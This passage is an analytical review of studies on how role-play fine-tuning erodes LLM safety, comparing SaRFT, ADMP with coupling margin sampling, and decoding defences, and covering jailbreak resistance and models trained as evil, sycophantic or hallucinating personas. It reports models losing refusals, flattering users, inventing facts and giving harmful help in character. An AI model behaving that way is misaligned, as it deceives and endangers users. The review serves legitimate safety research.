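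SaRFT prevented a larger share of the safety loss on Llama than on Gemma, but Llama with SaRFT still refused fewer harmful requests (87.08%) than Gemma did after full-parameter fine-tuning with no protection (91.44%). For a developer who can use either model, the choice of model matters at least as much as the protective method.

LoRA brought the SaRFT models' refusal rates much closer to those of the original models, at 93.55% on Llama, 92.93% on Qwen and 96.98% on Gemma. These rates were 1.1 to 1.5 points below the originals. But SEAL and Vaccine also improved greatly with LoRA, and SEAL slightly surpassed SaRFT on Llama (93.76%) and Gemma (97.28%). The abstract's claim that SaRFT "consistently outperforms" the other methods under both kinds of fine-tuning is therefore too strong.

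(Vaccine's share for Llama with LoRA comes from the three separate refusal rates, which average 92.81%. The average in the paper, 83.36%, doesn't match them.)

### What the character loses

SEAL succeeded with LoRA but lost some of SFT's improvement on RoleBench. The next table shows how much of that improvement each method kept, where 100% means the model gained as much as it did from plain SFT.

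| Method, with LoRA | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaRFT | 80% | 86% | 85% |
| SEAL | 44% | 80% | 67% |
| Vaccine | 26% | 41% | −3% |

A model that has learned nothing about its character will keep all its refusals, so a high refusal rate means little without the role-play score. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* makes the broader argument that a fine-tuned model's safety should be judged in relation to its capability. On Llama, SEAL refused 0.21 points more often than SaRFT but scored 2.17 points lower on RoleBench, where plain SFT gained only 6.12 points. On Gemma, SEAL refused 0.30 points more often and scored 1.76 points lower. Because the differences in refusals are too small to matter and the differences in role-play are substantial, most developers who want a character would prefer SaRFT.

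Zhao and colleagues call SaRFT's results Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method did better on safety or role-play without doing worse on the other. That is a weak claim when there are only two scores. With LoRA on Llama, SEAL and plain SFT are also Pareto-optimal, and plain SFT has the best RoleBench score but a much lower refusal rate than SaRFT. The stronger evidence for SaRFT is how little role-play performance it loses relative to the refusals it preserves.

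With full-parameter fine-tuning, SaRFT appears to lose no role-play performance. Its RoleBench score on Llama was 26.91, against 26.62 for SFT, and the two methods scored within about 0.1 of each other on the other two models. But this score is badly suited to detecting what SaRFT might damage. Zhao and colleagues average RAW and SPE, which measure accuracy and knowledge, and leave out CUS, which measures speaking style, on the grounds that each model plays only one character.

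SaRFT restrained Gaston's model on the most abrasive and exaggerated answers, which are presumably the ones that sound most like Gaston. A model with a blander voice could score as well on RAW, or even higher, because the reference answers aren't written in a character's voice. SaRFT's Gaston could therefore be much milder than the one trained with SFT, and the reported scores wouldn't show it.

The sample answers point in that direction, though Zhao and colleagues selected them. When the user asks about giving his mother bleach, SaRFT's Gaston calls the idea ridiculous and warns that it would be extremely dangerous. This is a much better answer than the SFT model's, which laughs, and it keeps a little of Gaston's character. When asked how to make bullets, SaRFT's Hawking refuses in the standard language of an AI assistant. The Hawking trained with SPPFT says that, as a physicist, he knows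 nothing about firearms, and suggests consulting an expert. That answer is ideal because it refuses while staying in character, but SPPFT has a much lower average refusal rate than SaRFT.

### Random answers work too

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the choice of answers matters by applying the same penalty to other parts of the data. They used Llama with full-parameter fine-tuning and kept the number of penalised answers the same for each character. One version penalised random answers, and another, called FLIP, penalised only answers that SaRFT had not selected. Two more chose answers using existing methods: one used SEAL's selection, and the other used Bi-Selection, He and colleagues' method of choosing training data by its similarity to known safe and harmful examples.

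| Answers under the penalty | Refusal rate | Recovery share | RoleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain SFT) | 72.97% | 0% | 26.62 |
| Random | 82.86% | 45% | 25.64 |
| FLIP | 82.26% | 42% | 25.81 |
| SEAL's selection | 81.22% | 37% | 26.54 |
| Bi-Selection | 82.33% | 42% | 26.41 |
| SaRFT's selection | 87.08% | 64% | 26.91 |

Penalising randomly chosen answers recovered 9.89 points of refusals, and penalising the answers SaRFT selects recovered 14.11. So most of SaRFT's benefit comes from holding the model near its original behaviour on some of the data, and the selection rule adds about four points. Even penalising the answers that SaRFT classifies as harmless worked almost as well as penalising random ones.

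The 4.2-point gap could easily be chance if single runs varied as much here as in He and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation was 8.6 points. The difference between two averages over ten characters would then have a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The runs here probably vary less, since each uses far more than the 100 examples in that experiment.

Two other results support the selection rule. The first is the role-play score. Random selection cost Llama about a point on RoleBench compared with SFT, roughly a fifth of what the model had gained, and SaRFT's selection cost it nothing. This makes sense if SaRFT leaves the model free to learn the answers that are most typical of the role prompt. (The doubts about RoleBench apply here as well.)

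The second is resistance to jailbreaks. Averaged over the five attacks, SaRFT raised Llama's refusal rate from 46.10% after SFT to 62.48%, reversing half of the drop that SFT had caused. With the penalty on random answers, the average was barely higher than after SFT. The paper reports it as 46.42%, but the rates for the five attacks average 48.42%. Bi-Selection reached 59.10% and SEAL's selection 58.40%.

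Randomly selected answers thus preserved many direct refusals but almost no resistance to jailbreaks, while all three deliberate selections preserved much more of that resistance. This is the best evidence that the choice of answers matters, but it doesn't strongly favour SaRFT's rule over the others, since Bi-Selection came within 3.4 points of SaRFT. SaRFT's clearest advantage over Bi-Selection and SEAL is that it doesn't need external safety data.

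Zhao and colleagues did not compare SaRFT with applying the penalty to all of a character's answers. Testing that at several values of $\lambda$ would show how many refusals a developer could keep at each level of role-play without selecting any data. If SaRFT kept no more refusals at the same RoleBench score, its scoring step would be unnecessary.

### The strength of the penalty

SaRFT adapts to a character in two ways. The selection rule automatically determines how many answers to restrain, and the researchers set $\lambda$ separately for every character, model and kind of fine-tuning. The second adjustment may well be larger, because $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1, while Gaston's share of selected answers is only about twice Hawking's.

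Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the penalty and turns SaRFT into plain SFT. The preprint's table lists a $\lambda$ of 0 in 30 of the 60 cases. With LoRA on Llama and Qwen, Freddy Krueger and Gaston have a value of 1, Deadpool and Dr. Frank-N-Furter have 0.5, Hawking has 0.25, and the other five characters have 0. The pattern is less clear with full-parameter fine-tuning. On Llama, for example, Queen Catherine and Stifler have the maximum, while Deadpool has 0.

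These zeros are provisional. Other numbers are corrupted in the digital text of the preprint, where 100 appears as "1.00", so anyone relying on the zeros should check them against the published conference paper. The sample answers about bullets also cast doubt on the zeros. They compare SaRFT with every method except SafeLoRA, which works only with LoRA, so they probably come from full-parameter fine-tuning. In that setting, Hawking's $\lambda$ is listed as 0 on both Llama and Qwen, which would make his SaRFT and SFT models the same, but their answers are completely different. The samples could come from Gemma, where his value is 0.5, or the difference could be due to random variation in training or in the answers.

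If the zeros are correct, the four villains and Hawking refused fewer AdvBench requests after plain SFT, on average, than the other five characters. With LoRA on Llama, the SaRFT models of those other five (Jack, Caesar, Queen Catherine, D'Artagnan and Stifler) would be the same as their SFT models. The ten SaRFT models refused 97.62% of requests on average, so these five would have averaged at least 95.2% even if they accounted for every failure. The average for all ten characters after plain SFT was 87.75%, so the villains and Hawking can have averaged at most 80.3%. The same calculation for Qwen gives at least 96.3% for the other five and at most 83.5% for the villains and Hawking.

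This would be better evidence that villainy matters than the four refusal rates Zhao and colleagues reported. The first group includes a five-year-old and a vulgar bully, neither of whom sounds like a chatbot, so an unusual voice alone would not explain the difference. However, an average can still hide one low rate, and the argument depends on zeros that may be errors.

Zhao and colleagues don't say how they chose the values. Queen Catherine's maximum on Llama is odd because her model had the highest of the four refusal rates they report after SFT, and those rates most likely come from Llama. They may have tried several values for each character and kept the best. If they judged the best value on the same harmful requests that they used for the final results, the recovery shares are too high, because some of the apparent benefit would come from picking lucky runs. They don't mention a separate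 set of requests for tuning, or say whether they also tuned the other methods for each character.

Tuning each character by hand would also be impractical for a developer with thousands of them. *The Rise of Darkness* (2025) proposes ADMP, which instead adjusts the balance between safety and character portrayal dynamically.

### Changing the output instead of the training

Decoding methods change how a trained model selects each word without changing the model itself. Zhao and colleagues tested two of these methods on the Llama models trained with full-parameter SFT.

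ROSE compares how likely each possible next word is under the normal prompt and under a "reverse" prompt that asks for unsafe behaviour, then suppresses words that the reverse prompt makes more likely. SaRFT uses much the same contrast, and Zhao and colleagues based their unsafe prompt on the work that introduced ROSE. SaRFT applies the contrast only once, to select training data, whereas ROSE has to run the model under both prompts for every word it produces.

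| Llama, full-parameter fine-tuning | Refusal rate | Recovery share | Role-play gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with ROSE | 94.48% | 97% | 42% |
| SFT with Self-CD | 77.53% | 21% | 54% |
| SaRFT | 87.08% | 64% | 106% |

ROSE restored nearly all the refusals and did better than SaRFT against jailbreaks, with an average of 72.18%. But it kept less than half of the role-play gain, probably because rude or boastful words are also more likely under a prompt that asks for disrespect. Suppressing such words removes a good part of Gaston's character.

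Self-CD was a poor candidate for this test and, unsurprisingly, restored few refusals. Its purpose is to stop models from refusing harmless questions that contain alarming words, which it does by comparing the model's output with and without an emphasis on safety.

None of Zhao and colleagues' safety tests includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A method that made the model refuse these requests would not lower its safety scores. RoleBench would detect a model that constantly refused ordinary questions, but probably not one that had become slightly too cautious. ROSE's 97% and SaRFT's 64% could each include some refusals that users would find absurd.

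No independent team appears to have repeated the SaRFT experiments. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues for the finding that role immersion weakens safeguards, particularly for negative characters, but the citation doesn't test that result. The paper proposes a different defence, in which the role-playing model and an attacker that targets the character's persona improve against each other. The SaRFT code is public and each model needs only about fifty updates, so a replication would take little effort or compute. Running each character several times, with the same $\lambda$ for all characters, would settle most of the doubts about how much the selection rule contributes.

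## Villain dialogue in a multi-character training set, and the ADMP method

SaRFT trains a separate model for each character. A developer with many characters may prefer to train one model on all of them, and can then adjust the share of villain dialogue in the training data. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues varied that share from zero to half. As it rose, the model's safety scores fell and its role-play scores improved.

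They also propose Adaptive Dynamic Multi-Preference (ADMP), a training method in which the model writes a role-play score and a safety score before each answer. ADMP did better on safety than SFT on both models they tried. But they measured safety only with SafetyBench, which doesn't measure refusal.

### Twenty-one villains

Tang and colleagues chose 21 villains by hand from RoleBench's 95 English characters, "based on their potential to generate biased or harmful content". About half are killers or supernatural monsters: Hannibal Lecter, Freddy Krueger, Jigsaw, John Doe, Jack Torrance, Tom Ripley, Travis Bickle, Lucifer Morningstar, the witch Mary Sibley, and the vampires Klaus Mikaelson and Lestat de Lioncourt. The others are HAL 9000, Colonel Hans Landa, Colonel Nathan Jessep, Andrew Detmer, Rorschach, the fraudster Jordan Belfort, the stage magician Robert Angier, Gaston, Dr. Frank-N-Furter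 and Jackie Moon. Moon is an odd choice, since he is the clownish owner of a basketball team in a Will Ferrell comedy.

The list mostly agrees with the labels that Zhao and colleagues gave their ten characters. It includes three of their four negative characters and none of their positive or complex ones. The exception is Deadpool, whom Zhao and colleagues label negative but Tang and colleagues leave out. The difference in criteria doesn't easily explain this. Zhao and colleagues judged personality and behaviour, while Tang and colleagues judged what a character might say, and Deadpool should qualify under both because he is a foul-mouthed mercenary.

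The criterion also makes the experiment slightly circular. If the annotators picked characters because their dialogue seemed likely to be offensive or biased, it is less surprising that training on that dialogue worsens scores for offensiveness and bias. The result is then evidence about the effect of offensive dialogue, and weaker evidence about whether a character's wickedness matters when his language is clean.

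### Six training sets of the same size

The researchers built six training sets from RoleBench and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each.

| Villain share | Villain dialogues | Other dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25,458 |
| 10% | 2,545 | 22,913 |
| 20% | 5,091 | 20,367 |
| 30% | 7,637 | 17,821 |
| 40% | 10,183 | 15,275 |
| 50% | 12,729 | 12,729 |

Keeping the training sets the same size matters because fine-tuning can weaken safety whatever the data contain. If the researchers had added villains on top of the 25,458 other dialogues, the 50% set would have been twice as large as the 0% set, and its model would have had twice as much training. The extra training could then have caused any drop in safety. Average question and answer lengths also differ by only about 1% between the sets, so longer answers can't explain the results either.

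Because the training set has a fixed size, every villain dialogue replaces another character's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding villain dialogues from that of removing others. Changing the share of villain dialogues also changes how often each character appears. In the 50% set, villains average about 600 dialogues each and other characters about 170. In RoleBench itself, 21 of the 95 characters (22%) are villains, so training on the whole dataset would be close to training on the 20% set.

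Tang and colleagues measured role-play with SocialBench, a test with 500 character profiles and more than 6,000 questions about how characters behave alone and in groups. Scores for knowledge of the character, style and the social behaviour of negative characters rose steadily with the villain share of the training set. The score for negative characters is close to a measure of how well the model plays villains, so it should improve when the model is trained on more of them.

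Safety scores fell steadily in both SafetyBench categories that the researchers tracked, offensiveness and bias, but the changes were small. Going from no villains to half villains lowered scores by at most about six points on bias and four on offensiveness, since the chart's axes run only from 0.34 to 0.40 for bias and from 0.68 to 0.72 for offensiveness. The role-play axis runs from 0.60 to 0.70.

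The trend is small but probably real. By chance alone, a score would fall at all five steps only once in 720 times. This is a better test of whether villains matter than four hand-picked refusal rates, because it uses 21 villains and a range of doses. But the researchers report only one run for each training set, and the test measures something quite different from refusal.

### Judging a remark and refusing a request

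A model could learn to insult people as Gaston does and still recognise an insult in a SafetyBench question. It could also score lower without becoming more dangerous, if training on character dialogue makes it worse at multiple-choice questions. None of the six models was tested on AdvBench or any other set of harmful requests, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on a cast that is half villains would explain how to make a bomb more readily than one trained on no villains.

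The two studies may also differ in the model they started from. Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Tang and colleagues name their model only as LLaMA-3-8B, which normally refers to the base model, before that training. If they used the base model, it would have refused few requests to begin with, and their experiment would test what a model without safety training learns from villains.

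SafetyBench has seven categories, including illegal activities, which seems closest to the harmful requests in other studies. The researchers tracked only two because of an earlier comparison of nine models, among them GPT-4 and several sizes of Llama 2 and Qwen. For each pair of a role-play score $U_i$ and a safety score $S_j$, they calculated

$$V_{ij} = \operatorname{Var}(U_i - S_j)$$

across the nine models, after normalising the scores. A large value means that the gap between the two scores varies a lot from model to model. They took this as a sign of conflict between role-play and safety, and it was largest for the social behaviour of negative characters. Offensiveness and bias stood out among the safety categories.

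The measure can mislead, because

$$\operatorname{Var}(U - S) = \operatorname{Var}(U) + \operatorname{Var}(S) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(U, S).$$

A score can have a high value simply because it varies widely between models, even if it rises and falls with safety. Models differ a lot in how well they play villains, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that playing villains well makes a model less safe.

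The researchers' evidence that a trade-off exists at all is weaker still. They converted each model's average safety $S$ and average role-play score $U$ into shares:

$$P_S = \frac{e^S}{e^S + e^U}, \qquad P_U = \frac{e^U}{e^S + e^U}.$$

The two shares always add up to 1, so one must fall whenever the other rises. A model that scored 0.9 on both would get shares of one half each, and so would a model that scored 0.1 on both. This calculation would show a trade-off for any set of models. The experiment with the six training sets is much better evidence, because the researchers changed one thing and measured both scores.

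### Risk coupling

According to Tang and colleagues, a villain is more dangerous in some conversations than in others. They call it risk coupling when a user's question touches on the character's own story and draws out his violence or prejudice. In their opening example, a user talks with the Joker about a plan, and the Joker explains how to make a bomb because the plot calls for it. The same character would probably be harmless if a user asked him to count fruits.

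Coupling could plausibly make a villain worse, and a test made up of plain requests could miss the answers he gives when a user draws him into the plot. But coupling can't be the whole explanation, because training on character dialogue also weakens refusal without it. After fine-tuning, the single-character models refused far fewer of AdvBench's requests, which have nothing to do with any film.

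The researchers offer only indirect evidence for the idea, a picture of the ADMP model's internal states for 500 prompts. The states for prompts that led to safe answers and those that led to unsafe ones were mixed together in layer 4 and formed separate clusters by layer 31. But ADMP trains the model to write a safety score before it answers, so its later layers have to separate safe cases from unsafe ones whatever makes them differ. A direct test would give a villain's model the same harmful request in plain words and as part of the story, then compare the answers.

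To measure coupling, the researchers had GPT-4 write a library of typical interactions for each villain. One prompt was for a confrontational line from someone the villain has wronged, and another was for a provocation that could draw out a prejudiced answer. The coupling score $G$ is the normalised average similarity between a user's question and the entries in the library. They computed the similarities with an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

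This score may miss the most dangerous questions. The two prompts produce accusations and provocations, so "How could you murder my brother?" should get a high score. A calm question about which chemicals the Joker bought might get a lower score, though the answer could do more harm.

Averaging also hides close matches. Suppose a question has a similarity of 1 to one library entry and 0.2 to 99 others. Its average is 0.208, almost the same as if all 100 similarities were 0.2. Using the highest similarity would avoid this.

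### Writing the scores before the answer

ADMP first labels the training data by scoring every example with two small reward models (models trained to grade answers). The safety model, which is based on GPT-2, takes only the question and the answer as input. The role-play model also takes the character. Tang and colleagues trained the role-play model on RoleBench and report an accuracy of 79.91%.

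They then insert both scores into the training text, just before the answer. If $r$ is the character's description, $x$ the question, $R_u$ and $R_s$ the role-play and safety scores, and $y_i$ the words of the answer, training minimises

$$L = -\ln p(R_u, R_s \mid r, x) - \sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid r, x, R_u, R_s, y_{<i}).$$

The first term teaches the model to predict suitable scores from the character and the question, and the second teaches it to write an answer that fits those scores. This is ordinary SFT on a slightly longer target, with no penalty and no second copy of the model. The training data contained 522,000 examples from all 95 characters.

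A dialogue with Hannibal Lecter shows how ADMP works. When a user asks for his favourite dish, the model generates a role-play score of 5.7 and a safety score of 30.6, then answers as Lecter, describing meals that reflect his guests' memories. When the user asks how he would kill a computer scientist, the scores drop to −4.5 and 11.6. Lecter mentions getting rid of the evidence, then moves on to a lobster bisque in the victim's honour.

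To check whether the answers match the scores, the researchers generated 20 sets of scores and answers for each of 500 prompts and graded the answers with the reward models. The scores the model wrote rose with those the reward models gave, more clearly for safety than for role-play. This shows that the model learned to imitate the reward models. The example dialogues raise some doubt about whether the reward models recognise danger. The model wrote a safety score of −8.1 before the Joker told a user that he never gets bored of chaos, but 11.6 before Lecter shared his thoughts on murder. The safety score may depend more on how menacing an answer sounds than on what somebody could do with it.

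### Coupling margin sampling

Questions that provoke a villain about his own story are rare in RoleBench, so the researchers added a second stage called coupling margin sampling (CMS). They picked 4,886 examples closely tied to the 21 villains' stories and calculated $G$ for each. They derived a safety weight from $G$ and converted it into target scores. They then gave the ADMP model these targets and had it write 20 new answers to each question. If the safety reward model scored an answer above a threshold, they added it to the training data for another round.

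The safety weight $w_s$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mu = w_{\min} + (w_{\max} - w_{\min})\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(G - 0.5)}}, \qquad \sigma = 1 - G.$$

The role-play weight is $w_u = 1 - w_s$, where $w_s$ is the safety weight. As coupling increases, the mean of $w_s$ rises and its spread narrows, so risky questions reliably get a high safety weight while other questions get widely varying weights.

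For example, if $w_{\min} = 0.5$, $w_{\max} = 1$, $k = 5$ and $G = 0.9$, the fraction in the formula is $1/(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.88$, so the mean is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.94$. If $G = 0.1$ instead, the fraction is $1/(1 + e^{2}) \approx 0.12$ and the mean is 0.56.

| | $G = 0.9$ | $G = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean safety weight | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Role-play weight at the mean | 0.06 | 0.44 |

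The weights then become target scores:

$$\text{safety target} = R_s^{\max}, \qquad \text{role-play target} = R_u^{\min} + 2w_u\,(R_u^{\max} - R_u^{\min}).$$

If role-play scores run from −10 to 10, the role-play target is about −7.6 for the closely coupled question and 7.6 for the other. The safety target is the maximum for both, so the safety weight affects only the role-play target, which is lower when the coupling is closer. On a question about Lecter's murders, the model is trained to give an answer that is as safe as possible and hardly sounds like Lecter.

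Tang and colleagues derive these targets from an optimisation problem, but in the case they use, the weights drop out of the solution. They reintroduce the role-play weight by making one of the constants depend on it. The rule may still work well, but the derivation gives no extra reason to expect it to.

The spread is also so wide that, with the constants above, about 58% of the safety weights drawn at $G = 0.1$ fall below 0 or above 1. A safety weight of 1.5 would make the role-play weight −0.5 and the role-play target −30, on a scale whose minimum is −10. The researchers probably limited such values to the allowed range, but they don't say so.

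They also tested the constant $k$, which controls how sharply the safety weight responds to coupling, and they describe its influence as strong. But on their chart, the results for values of $k$ from 1 to 10 all fit on a safety axis from 0.646 to 0.650 and a role-play axis from 0.628 to 0.631. Differences that small are more likely to be noise. The threshold for keeping answers had a larger effect. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased safety and slightly reduced role-play, on a chart with a safety axis from 0.62 to 0.65 and a role-play axis from 0.621 to 0.635.

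### What ADMP and CMS gained

Tang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407, a base model with 12 billion parameters. They did all training with LoRA on compressed (4-bit) versions of the models. They measured safety as the average of the offensiveness and bias scores from SafetyBench, and role-play as the average of five SocialBench scores. Higher is better for both.

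| Method | Llama, safety | Llama, role-play | Mistral-Nemo, safety | Mistral-Nemo, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 |
| ADMP | 0.594 | 0.618 | 0.680 | 0.711 |
| ADMP+CMS | 0.649 | 0.633 | 0.722 | 0.644 |

ADMP alone improved both scores on both models. Adding CMS raised safety further, to 9.9 points above SFT on Llama and 7.7 above it on Mistral-Nemo. (The separate scores for ADMP on Llama average 0.589, slightly less than the 0.594 in the paper.)

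The researchers describe the loss in role-play quality from CMS as minimal. CMS did not lower the role-play score on Llama, but on Mistral-Nemo the score fell from 0.711 to 0.644, which is below plain SFT. All five parts of the score fell, and the one for neutral characters fell most, from 0.688 to 0.562. A developer using Mistral-Nemo would have to choose between 4.2 more points of safety and 6.7 more points of role-play. For most character products built on that model, ADMP without CMS looks like the better choice.

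CMS improved the bias score on Llama, from 0.613 to 0.744, and the offensiveness score on Mistral-Nemo, from 0.597 to 0.677. On each model, the other score barely changed. If CMS taught models to recognise risky conversations, one would expect the two models to improve in more similar ways. Each method was run only once, though, so some of the difference could be chance.

It is also unclear how well these models could answer multiple-choice questions at all. If the offensiveness questions had two options each, guessing would score about 0.5, slightly above Llama's 0.468 after SFT. Part of the gain from ADMP could then come from a recovered ability to answer such questions. Llama's 0.468 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.68 to 0.72 on the chart for the villain-share experiment, even though both come from role-play fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B, because the chart's scores are normalised.

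The results table has no scores from before fine-tuning, so the safety loss and the share recovered can't be calculated. ADMP+CMS could have restored all the safety that SFT removed or only a small part of it, and SFT might even have made the base models safer. For the same reason, these gains can't be compared with SaRFT's recovery of 56% to 91%.

The researchers removed parts of the method in turn. Training on the original data plus the answers from CMS, without written scores, still beat SFT, so part of the benefit comes from adding safer answers to the villains' data. Repeating CMS helped less after the first round, and safety began to decline after several rounds. The researchers attribute this decline to worse sampled answers.

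### Preference training for better acting

Tang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to improve a model after SFT. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred ($a^+$) and one rejected ($a^-$). For each pair it minimises

$$-\ln \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(a^+)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(a^+)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(a^-)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(a^-)}\right]\right),$$

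where $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model's probability before this stage and $\beta$ sets how strongly the model stays close to it. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. ORPO and SimPO pursue the same aim without a reference copy of the model.

| Method | Llama, safety | Llama, role-play | Mistral-Nemo, safety | Mistral-Nemo, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
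| SFT | 0.550 | 0.593 | 0.645 | 0.673 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.597 | 0.684 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 0.482 | 0.632 | 0.654 | 0.675 |
| SFT, then SimPO | 0.390 | 0.617 | 0.598 | 0.599 |

DPO lowered safety by 7.5 points on Llama and 4.8 on Mistral-Nemo, and improved role-play by two points or less. On Llama, almost all of the safety loss from DPO, ORPO and SimPO was in the bias score. It fell from 0.632 to about 0.50 with DPO and ORPO, and to 0.321 with SimPO, even though SimPO's learning rate was 200 times lower than DPO's. On Mistral-Nemo, ORPO did slightly better than SFT on both role-play and safety, so preference training doesn't always make safety worse.

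The choice of preference pairs probably caused the damage. The researchers took the preferences from rankings in RoleBench, a role-play dataset, and those rankings presumably favour the answer that sounds more like the character. If Gaston's ruder answer wins each time, DPO will make the model ruder. The results are therefore weak evidence about DPO with pairs in which the preferred answer is both in character and safe. They also show a risk for developers who collect user ratings, because users who enjoy a convincing villain may give high ratings to answers that weaken safety.

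MODPO and RiC did use a safety reward alongside the role-play reward, but still scored below SFT on safety and role-play for both models. Tang and colleagues suggest that the two goals compete during training. Poor tuning could also explain the low scores, particularly for RiC, whose method of turning weights into target scores was the basis for the one in CMS.

### Three judges and 250 dialogues

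Multiple-choice scores can't show how a villain behaves in conversation, so the researchers also ran a small human evaluation. Three graduate students talked with five villains: the Joker, Hannibal Lecter, Anton Chigurh, Voldemort and Norman Bates. Each villain was played by models trained with ADMP+CMS, SFT, DPO, ORPO and RiC, in dialogues of up to four turns. The students produced 50 dialogues per model, 250 in all. They then compared pairs of dialogues from one another's sessions, without knowing which models had produced them, and judged which dialogue was more in character and which was safer.

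The judges rated ADMP+CMS safer than the rival methods and about equal on role-play. They agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.68 for safety and 0.65 for role-play, though the researchers measured this on a separate set of public dialogues. The comparison used fifty dialogues per model, only ten per character. If each dialogue entered one comparison with a rival method, a win rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so ADMP+CMS could be worse at role-play despite the roughly equal result.

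Only Lecter is on the list of 21 villains, so the other four were probably new to the models. That makes the evaluation a useful test of whether the method carries over to new characters, but the researchers don't break down the results by character. In the published dialogues, the model wrote positive safety scores for all four of Lecter's answers and negative ones for all four of Chigurh's. The users in those dialogues taunt Chigurh and are polite to Lecter, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that CMS works best for villains in its training data.

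The sample answers also show how hard it is to judge a villain's safety by his words. Tang and colleagues criticise the SFT model's Lecter for giving operational details about killing the computer scientist, but he says only that he would win the man's trust and dispose of him discreetly, which nobody could use as instructions. The ADMP+CMS version is gentler in tone and contains about as little usable detail.

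Its Joker is gentler too. When asked where he draws the line, he says he won't hurt children or target the innocent. The researchers count this as a success for safety that keeps the character intact, but a Joker who spares the innocent is a different character. Yi and colleagues found that prompted models with strong safety training were especially bad at playing villains, so a judge who prefers the milder answer may be rewarding worse acting. To tell safer answers from worse acting, the researchers would have needed to ask the villains for something dangerous, such as the recipe for the Joker's bomb, and check whether the answer would work.

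## Models trained on evil, sycophantic and hallucinating characters

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer as nameless characters with one trait each: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one that flatters the user and agrees with everything, or a hallucinating one that confidently makes things up. Such characters are easier to compare than named villains, who differ in voice and story as well as in wickedness. On subjects outside the training data, the evil trait showed less strongly than the other two. But in a test with harmful requests, the evil models gave usable help about as often as the hallucinating models and more often than the sycophantic ones.

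### The same questions in three voices

Su and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They took questions about health, career development and car maintenance from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025). GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers per subject for each character. Because the questions are the same for every character, any difference between two characters has to come from the answers.

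In one of the health questions, the user's right ankle hurts after cold showers.

| Training set | Answer |
|---|---|
| Correct advice | Explains that sudden cold constricts blood vessels; suggests changing temperature gradually and seeing a professional if the pain persists |
| Evil | Mentions poor circulation, inflammation and nerve trouble; relishes the thought of chronic pain and says to ignore it |
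| Sycophantic | Praises the user's intelligence at length; mentions much the same causes and recommends a professional |
| Hallucinating | Invents a condition called "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and recommends enchanted copper anklets |

The evil answer gets its facts roughly right but gives harmful advice. The sycophantic answer is silly in tone, but following it would not harm a user.

Su and colleagues trained their models on the data three times, two examples at a time. With all 6,000 answers, that is about 9,000 weight updates, compared with roughly fifty for each of Zhao and colleagues' single-character models. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how much damage a short round of role-play training would do. Su and colleagues also don't say whether they used LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning.

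GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers in two ways. The misalignment score runs from 0 to 100 and counts only a clear intent to harm or control people, or the promotion of illegal or plainly unethical acts. Rude and mistaken answers don't count. The trait expression score measures how strongly an answer shows the character's trait. Here the judge assigns a probability $p_s$ to each whole number $s$ from 0 to 100, and the score is

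$$\text{TES} = \frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}.$$

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to the number 80, 0.3 to the number 90, and 0.2 to the refusal label. The score is $(40 + 27)/0.8 \approx 84$, which leaves out the 0.2 for refusal. If the total probability on numbers is below 0.25, Su and colleagues discard the answer. The trait score therefore describes only the answers a model gives when it doesn't refuse, and a model that refused half of all questions could still score very high.

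### Why evil comes through less strongly

Su and colleagues trained each model on one subject and tested it on others to see how far its character spread. For example, a model trained on health answers was asked about careers and cars. All three characters carried over to new subjects, on both Llama and Qwen. They describe the evil trait as "comparatively attenuated", with substantially higher scores for sycophancy and hallucination.

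The scores are hard to compare across traits because each trait has its own scale, so they are only weak evidence against the claim that villains are the worst characters to train on. A high evil score requires malice, hatred and an active wish to make people suffer, while a high sycophancy score requires only too much praise and agreement. Ordinary chatbots also already flatter and invent things, so their sycophancy and hallucination scores start out higher than their evil scores.

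A model also has fewer opportunities to be evil than to flatter or invent facts. It can add a compliment or a false claim to almost any reply, but it's hard to be cruel while translating a sentence. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) instructed a small Qwen model to be evil and gave it 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. Only 822 of the answers scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness. The model's safety training may explain some of the shortfall, but many everyday questions also offer little opportunity to be evil.

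Safety training may also help explain the low evil score. Yi and colleagues found that prompted chat models played villains worse than any other kind of character, and some of that resistance could remain after fine-tuning. But refusals can't directly explain the low score, because the trait score excludes them.

### Usable help with harmful requests

A trait can spread widely and do little harm. In a hypothetical example, one model flatters the user in 90% of its answers and causes harm in 1% of those, while another is cruel in 20% of its answers and causes harm in half of those. The cruel model therefore does harm in 10% of its answers, compared with 0.9% for the flattering model.

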